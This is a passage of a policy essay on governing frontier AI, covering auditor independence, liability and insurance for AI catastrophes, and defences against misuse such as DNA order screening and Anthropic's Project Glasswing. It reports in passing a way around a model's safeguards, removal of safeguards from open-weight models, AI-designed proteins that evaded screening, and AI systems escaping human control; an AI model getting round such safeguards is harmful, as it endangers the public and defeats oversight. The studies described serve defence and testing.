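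Inspectors concluded that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures don't measure how many company accounts are wrong, because inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits and an auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence.

Inspection seems to improve auditors' work. Some countries refused to let the board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with those the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from random assignment in Gujarat.

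Auditors have also cheated on inspections of their own work. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from board employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Gujarat's repeat visits, by contrast, worked partly because auditors did not know which readings the colleges would check.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

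Illinois has adopted the feature that made Gujarat's old system fail. It bans payments that depend on an audit's result, but auditors can still hope to be hired again, which is their main reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $500,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for four more years. A harsh report that loses the client would cost the auditor $2 million, even though no payment depended on its findings.

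| System | Who picks the auditor or tester? | Who pays? | Who checks their work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | A central fund | Colleges, through surprise visits |
| US financial audits | The company's independent directors | The company | The oversight board |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No dedicated body |
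| Federal draft | The developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer | CAISI's director |
| June 2026 order | The government | The government | Nobody outside the government |

The federal draft resembles the financial audit system created after Enron. Developers would still choose their verifiers, but verifiers could lose their licences, and the director could order another audit to check an earlier finding. This is probably better than Illinois's approach, although the high rate of deficiencies in financial audits suggests that inspection alone does not solve the problem.

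The research centres in the Federation's proposal would not need developers' money, but the Department of Defense would designate them. The same department blacklisted Anthropic, so the company might reasonably doubt the centres' independence.

A legislature could avoid both kinds of dependence by copying Gujarat more closely. Each large developer would pay a fee into a common fund and be assigned an auditor by lottery from a list of qualified firms. The lottery matters as much as the fund, because an official who chose the auditor could send a hostile one to a company he disliked. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at a frontier developer. A company would also need the right to reject an auditor that works for a competitor.

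Surprise checks would suit some of an AI auditor's work. A second auditor could re-examine a sample of approval records, and a second laboratory could repeat a sample of capability tests on the same model. Nobody could check a judgement about acceptable risk in this way, because there is no correct measurement to compare it with. This is a reason to keep that judgement out of the auditor's job, or at least to publish it separately.

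Accurate audits will also do less good if bad results have no consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants could have their electricity cut off, while an Illinois developer risks only a fine too small to affect it much. The Illinois audits will therefore depend mostly on publicity, which will be limited by how much of each report the developer redacts.

### The supply of auditors

A common objection is that too few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. The best experts often work for the developers or own shares in them, and a small audit firm that relies on one large client is hardly independent.

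The shortage matters less for compliance audits than for capability tests. An experienced security auditor, with help from a few specialists, can check whether a manager signed an approval form. Few audits would be needed. If ten companies qualified, Illinois would require ten a year and the federal draft at least twenty. The delay until 2028 also gives firms time to recruit. METR and Redwood Research have already investigated one serious incident.

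Gujarat's experience is mildly encouraging, because more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed when the fee covered the real cost of the work. But those auditors already had the necessary skills and had lacked only a reason to use them. Higher fees cannot quickly produce people who know how to test whether a model would help with a biological weapon. Governments have an advantage in this testing because they employ weapons specialists who can see classified information.

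If there are too few good testers, a strict audit requirement could make things worse by rewarding firms that write convincing reports without much expertise. Legislators could begin with compliance audits and require private capability tests only once several independent teams can reproduce each other's results.

### When accreditation becomes licensing

Somebody has to keep incompetent auditors out, but whoever does so gains power over the companies that need an audit. In financial auditing, for example, a public company must use a registered firm. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox's *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that these firms had generally done worse work. The rules therefore probably improved quality, but they also left companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

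With only three or four AI verifiers, a hostile official could do much more damage. A CAISI director could withdraw the licence of the one verifier willing to approve a disliked company's safeguards, or order repeated extra audits. The company could still legally release its models under the federal draft, but it might face daily fines without a valid audit. It would soon want to know the director's views before each release.

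A law could make this harder by stating that no release depends on an audit's result and by excusing developers from fines if no verifier is available. It could also require published standards for accreditation, allow quick appeals to a court and limit extra audits per year. The draft's three-year expiry date also helps, since Congress would have to renew the system after seeing how officials had used it.

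Moving accreditation outside the government would only partly reduce political pressure. Congress tried to protect members of the accounting oversight board from dismissal, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that these protections limited the president's control too much. A purely private accreditor would avoid that problem, though developers might come to dominate it.

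Illinois avoids the danger by having no accreditor, but this lets weak auditors compete for work. The state could improve on this by paying a second firm to repeat part of each audit and publishing any disagreement. An auditor with a record of missed violations would then lose credibility with investors and courts, without any official deciding who may audit.

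## Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm its model causes, so it works mostly after something goes wrong, while audits and government tests examine a model beforehand. Liability appeals to people who fear concentrated power, because a developer needs no official's approval to release a model. An injured person has to sue, and a judge or jury decides only that case. The main exception is a suit by the state, such as California's public nuisance case against OpenAI.

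Supporters disagree about how much liability can do. Three scholars had called tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and damage, a "gap-filler" until governments create proper regulation. In reply, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that it should be the main way to govern AI.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

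A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers as a result. Judges sometimes express the test as a formula, under which a company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of an accident, and L is the loss. By this test, a company would be negligent if it skipped a $5 million safeguard that would prevent $10 million of damage on average. But the victim has to prove which precaution was missing, and the company holds most of the records.

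Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that the law should treat frontier AI much as it treats other activities under strict liability, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for safeguards that no court would yet expect. It also makes the developer pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

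Punitive damages are an extra sum on top of compensation, meant to punish and deter. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

### When the company cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Liability gives such a company too little incentive to prevent that harm. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. A safeguard that removed a 0.1% chance of this disaster would be worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer, so the developer would reject it at a price of $300 million.

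Smaller disasters could also bankrupt some developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure against, but that many AI startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly since he wrote and might have raised the money from investors.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition for customers and founders' optimism matter more. His argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but in the $1 trillion example even a very rich developer can ignore 90% of the harm.

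### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to collect some of the missing money early. When a developer causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk it took. In simplified form:

punitive award = (chance of disaster × harm the company could not pay for) / chance of a near miss

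Suppose the developer in the example also faces a 10% chance of a near miss with the same cause. The award would be (0.001 × $900 billion) / 0.1, or $9 billion. The developer could pay that, and a 10% chance of paying it would add $900 million to its expected costs. Its expected liability for the disaster itself is $100 million, so the total would equal the full $1 billion of expected harm.

American courts would probably not allow such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages. If the near miss caused $10 million of damage, the limit would be around $90 million, a hundredth of what the formula requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case, as most of a catastrophe's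 potential victims would not be.

The formula also depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If the jury estimated it at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall from $9 billion to $900 million. A jury that disliked the company could choose the higher estimate.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making the damages award depend heavily on how much a precaution against the small accident would also reduce the large risk. For example, better isolation of dangerous tests should earn a developer much more credit than a filter that stops an agent from sending embarrassing emails.

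In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that some disasters may come without any near miss, leaving nothing to sue over. He adds that liability cannot sensibly make a leading laboratory pay for the recklessness its progress provokes in rivals.

### Liability in current law

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling critical harm. If a violation hurt someone or damaged property, the attorney general could have sought damages, punitive damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers.

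SB 53 contains no such duty of care. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away liability provisions and weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, and a developer's published safety framework may help them, because a lawyer can cite a broken promise in it as evidence of carelessness.

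Courts have begun to apply existing liability law to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. In a separate case in May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over a story ChatGPT had invented about him, finding that he had not shown the company was negligent.

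The largest award came in August 2025, when a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a death in a 2019 car crash involving its Autopilot system. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, yet $200 million of the award was punitive. Juries are evidently willing to punish a developer even when a human user was mostly at fault. But the victims in this case knew which product was involved, and victims of an anonymous cyberattack or an epidemic might not.

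Some legislators want to limit lawsuits through safe harbours, which protect companies that meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish technical documentation and are not reckless. An early version of California's SB 813 offered a defence against injury claims to developers certified by state-approved private bodies. Illinois's SB 3444, proposed in 2026, would shield frontier developers even from claims over critical harms, if they published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly.

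A safe harbour can reward good practice, but its value depends on its conditions. Publishing a report takes little effort, and granting immunity in return would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm most where it is already weakest. Stricter conditions would make the safe harbour more useful, but they would also give the body that certifies developers some of the power of a licensing agency.

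### What insurers will cover

Liability insurance can pay victims when a company cannot. Most existing policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. According to Trout, insurance brokers in 2025 expected ordinary policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, such as those caused by a chatbot's false information. But he thinks those policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which account for many of the catastrophes people fear from AI.

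Insurers have since begun to withdraw from smaller AI risks too. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, says that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most policyholders have not checked whether they are still covered. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the government should help build a proper market for AI insurance, because companies will adopt AI faster if they can insure it.

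Developers themselves have little insurance. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers are able to pay, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026). Insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

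Insurers particularly fear many claims at once. House fires rarely strike a thousand homes together, so the premiums of owners who had no fire can pay for the one who did. But if a thousand companies use the same AI model, one flaw can hurt all of them on the same day. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford a mistake of this kind.

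New insurance is appearing for companies that use AI. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor its clients' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*, 2026). That much capital can help cover an agent's costly error, but not a catastrophe.

### Making insurance compulsory

Since developers are unlikely to buy catastrophe cover voluntarily, Trout wants the law to require it. He warns against a broad rule that makes many companies buy perhaps $100 million of cover each. Under such a rule, he argues, insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophic risks, and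 ban captives.

Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of that amount, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects no ordinary insurer to cover more than $500 million. Above that, developers could form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or the government could force insurance companies into a pool. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose money if a disaster happens.

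In the $1 trillion example, adding $2 billion of insurance to the developer's $100 billion raises the share of the damage it can pay from 10% to 10.2%. Compulsory insurance therefore does little about developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause. It is useful mainly because the developer pays for risk every year, even before an accident, and because an insurer with money at stake inspects the developer's safeguards.

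Insurers will struggle to price the risk without past disasters to study. Trout argues that they can still demand specific precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require clients to use more than a password to log in. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would increase the required cover as models become more dangerous, but somebody would then have to measure the danger and would have considerable discretion in doing so.

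A mandate could also let an insurer decide who may develop AI. If developers must have insurance to operate and only one insurer offers it, that insurer can stop a developer by refusing cover. Trout favours a single specialised insurer because it would have more reason to invest in safety research. But if the developers owned it, the leading ones could use it to overcharge a new rival. A legislature could reduce this danger by guaranteeing cover to every developer at a published maximum price and letting a court review any conditions.

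### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power has had compulsory liability insurance for almost seventy years. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they could not insure against a large accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes the reactor owner responsible for all damage to the public and takes away most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of money available for one accident:

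| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the plant | $500 million |
| Shared layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Above the cap of $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

Owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. This gives every owner a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. AI has far fewer companies to share the cost, and ten developers would have to promise $1.5 billion each to match the reactor owners' $15 billion.

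The system's largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, around half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. No American accident has ever reached the shared layer. The system paid quickly for simple losses but slowly for disputed ones, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

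The primary cover comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. Its engineers inspect reactors, review accidents and planned modifications, and examine emergency plans, fire protection, workers' radiation exposure and releases into the environment, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*. A 1980 paper, *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, reports that the inspections concentrate on safety programmes and management. An AI insurer could similarly examine how a developer isolates its tests and who can stop them.

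The inspections affect the price, since a badly rated plant pays a surcharge. Trout reports that these ratings broadly agree with the regulator's findings. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers already knew that reactors could melt down. They completely failed to price terrorism before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, and an unfamiliar AI disaster could also surprise them. Nuclear insurers also work alongside a regulator that licenses every reactor, so their record does not prove that insurance can replace regulation.

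Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion for Congress or the victims to cover. Supporters answer that victims get a guaranteed source of money at little cost to taxpayers, whereas an owner with unlimited liability might go bankrupt after paying much less. The shared layer does make more money available than many owners could pay alone, but the cap also relieves a rich owner of costs it could have paid.

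The same cap would be a mistake for frontier AI. If an AI disaster caused $1 trillion in damage, a developer with $100 billion could pay for 10% of it, but the cap would limit its liability to 1.6%, giving it less reason to be careful. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) would keep a cap for AI to make the risk insurable, but set it well above what developers could pay. He mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which extra liability would probably not make them more careful. Insurers could cover only a small part of that sum, so developers would remain responsible for the rest.

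## Strengthening defences against misuse

Liability can make a developer more careful, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Resilience measures are meant to make that criminal's attack fail, or do less damage, by strengthening its likely targets. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and software makers can use the best AI models to fix their code before attackers get similar models.

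### The adaptation buffer

The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a capable model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that this cannot work for long because a given dangerous ability gets cheaper every year, so the government has to watch more and more people. Licensing would be hard to sustain for the same reason. She imagines that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

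She calls the time between the first frontier model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability an adaptation buffer. If training cost is the only obstacle, its length is roughly

buffer in years = log(cost today / cost an attacker can afford) / log(yearly fall in cost)

where a sixfold yearly fall counts as 6. Suppose a dangerous model costs $200 million to train today and a criminal group can spend $1 million. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for training efficiency, the buffer lasts about three years.

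The buffer ends much sooner if somebody publishes or steals the model's weights, because an attacker then pays only to run the model. Running a model is also getting cheaper. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, *Project Glasswing* (2026), set a price of $25 per million input tokens. A later model in the same class costs $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a fall of 68% in about seven months, or roughly sevenfold a year if it continued, though list prices also reflect what a company thinks customers will pay.

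Recent estimates suggest the buffer is short. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

Toner wants governments to use this time to help infrastructure companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She also supports lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, and objects only to trying to keep an ability scarce forever. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

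Kapoor and Narayanan add that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that makes training cheap could make it fail. They point to computer worms, which once let teenagers bring down major websites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, distributing fixes faster and paying people who reported flaws, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Automated tools for finding flaws have also been free for years, and defenders have gained a lot from them because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the early years were painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

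They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures to spend money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas an executive can restrict a company with one order. Their preferred policy therefore depends on work they think the US government does badly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had lost more than a third of its staff by April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to another $707 million.

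### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

AI might tell someone how to make a virus, but that person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, which gives those companies a chance to stop an attack.

When a customer orders synthetic DNA, the company's software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist checks whether the sequence is a threat, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. It can then fill the order, ask for more evidence, refuse, or alert the authorities. Some laboratories now make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so the sequences made on those machines need screening too.

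Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA voluntarily screen orders under a common protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. A new U.S. federal policy covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A privately funded company can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close this gap and points out that the legislative text already exists.

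Britain has had voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids since 2024. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would make screening compulsory in the EU if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules might also lead foreign suppliers to start screening, without any treaty, to keep their American customers.

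Voluntary screening did badly in its best-known test. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers for *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Thirty-six suppliers shipped the DNA. A buyer would still have needed considerable skill to turn the fragments into a virus, but the test suggests that a company with a screening system can still miss a disguised order.

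AI can also help people evade the software. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and found that screening tools missed many of them. The tools' makers then improved their software, which caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Still, the defenders found and mostly fixed the weakness before any known attacker used it, which is what Toner hopes an adaptation buffer will allow.

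The field's own goals show how far screening has to go. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe targets for 2030 that include getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and getting 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even the second target would leave an attacker with a good chance. If each supplier independently had a 10% chance of missing an order, someone who tried five suppliers would have a 41% chance of getting it past at least one:

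1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weak. Companies could do even more by telling one another about refused orders, which would make an attacker's second attempt riskier than the first.

A screening law would give officials very little control over AI. They could influence which sequences count as dangerous, and a list that was too long would delay legitimate research. But they could not use the list to block a model or punish a developer.

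### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Defenders can use the buffer more directly in computer security, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for them. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

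Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, an independent developer's response, supported the restriction. Anthropic widened access in several steps:

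| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation |
| June 2 | About 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations |
| August 21 | Business customers, who could have Mythos 5 scan their code but could not use the model directly |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

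Organisations that control their own code fixed many flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By the time of that update, the project's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed.

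Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that by November 2, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic and its contractors had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and the projects had fixed 629. If all those fixes came after the April launch, the projects fixed about 90 a month, and fixing the remaining 4,458 at that pace would take about four years. The pace could improve, since many of the reports are recent. But rivals may match Mythos long before volunteers have fixed the remaining flaws.

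VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, a figure also reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the larger figure includes every fix a project has released, even if its maintainers never replied to Anthropic. The larger figure better measures what was repaired, but it is still only 12% of the reported flaws.

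VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on volunteers is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they did not describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic says outside experts confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

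KIberblick also runs a small AI scanning service, which checks every finding before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. KIberblick has an interest in making its method look good, and 120 reports are far easier to handle than 5,000. But its results fit Anthropic's conclusion that the bottleneck is now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security. The credits can help if models write good fixes, but someone still has to review those fixes.

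VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. It is not enough on its own to show which explanation is right, because attackers never exploit most published flaws, whoever finds them.

### Who chooses the defenders

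Early access protects the organisations that get it, while others have to wait. According to Axios, CISA, the civilian agency responsible for defending American networks, did not have Mythos Preview in April, but the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks, was already using it. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Foreign governments and companies had even less influence over the choice. A senior supervisor at Germany's central bank urged the EU to seek access because only some American banks had the model, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). The Decoder reported that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. That agency had not been able to test the model. By June, NATO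 and the EU's cybersecurity agency had reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The choice also affects competition between security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but access to the best models now matters as well. OpenAI has a selective programme of its own. A startup without access may lose customers to an established firm that has it, even if the startup's engineers are better.

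The US government was also involved in these choices. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing the expansion with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The larger expansion in June followed several weeks of work with officials.

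Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not affect Mythos Preview, but anyone using Mythos 5 for defence lost access without warning. The order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it said exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

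While a model is too dangerous for everyone to have, somebody has to choose who gets access, but the choice can follow published rules. Anthropic has given one criterion: for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is sensible for a first round, but no small hospital could meet it. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about organisations such as small hospitals, schools and local governments, which have few security staff. Some of these would still benefit when their suppliers fixed shared software, if they installed the updates.

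Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run such projects. That would take the choice away from a company with commercial interests. But the body could favour its own members, so it would need open criteria, deadlines and a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

Giving defenders the model's results instead of the model could make the choice of who gets access less important. Under the August change, described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a customer can receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic can offer this to many more organisations because a malicious customer has less to gain. The customers still depend on Anthropic, and on the government's permission for it to operate.

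### Whether attack outruns defence

Critics think resilience fails unless governments also restrict access to models. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose 2025 paper Toner was answering, want to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models. Their position is strongest in biology, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defence may have to protect everyone.

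A vaccine designed after an attack could arrive too late, even if AI designed it within hours, because testing and manufacturing take time. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first widely tested vaccine won approval in Britain that December. Governments and companies now hope to cut this to 100 days. But in an extreme scenario where nothing slowed the spread, an outbreak that began with one case and doubled every three days would pass eight billion cases in 99 days.

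Some defences work before anyone has identified the virus and don't require predicting which one an attacker will choose. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, recommends searching wastewater for genetic material that is growing exponentially, stockpiling better masks, and cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, masks that halved transmission and air cleaning that halved it again would reduce the number to 0.75. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, similarly combine DNA screening with disease monitoring, ways to identify attackers, and emergency response.

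Most of this equipment does not yet exist on the necessary scale, so Todd also wants developers to protect their models from theft. He argues that publishing every model would eventually mean publishing the ability to make advanced bioweapons. Toner concedes that society would probably cope badly if several new threats arrived within a few years, but she still thinks preparing for them is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

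Evidence on how much current models help a biological attacker is limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. These results were reassuring about models from the summer of 2025, but the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

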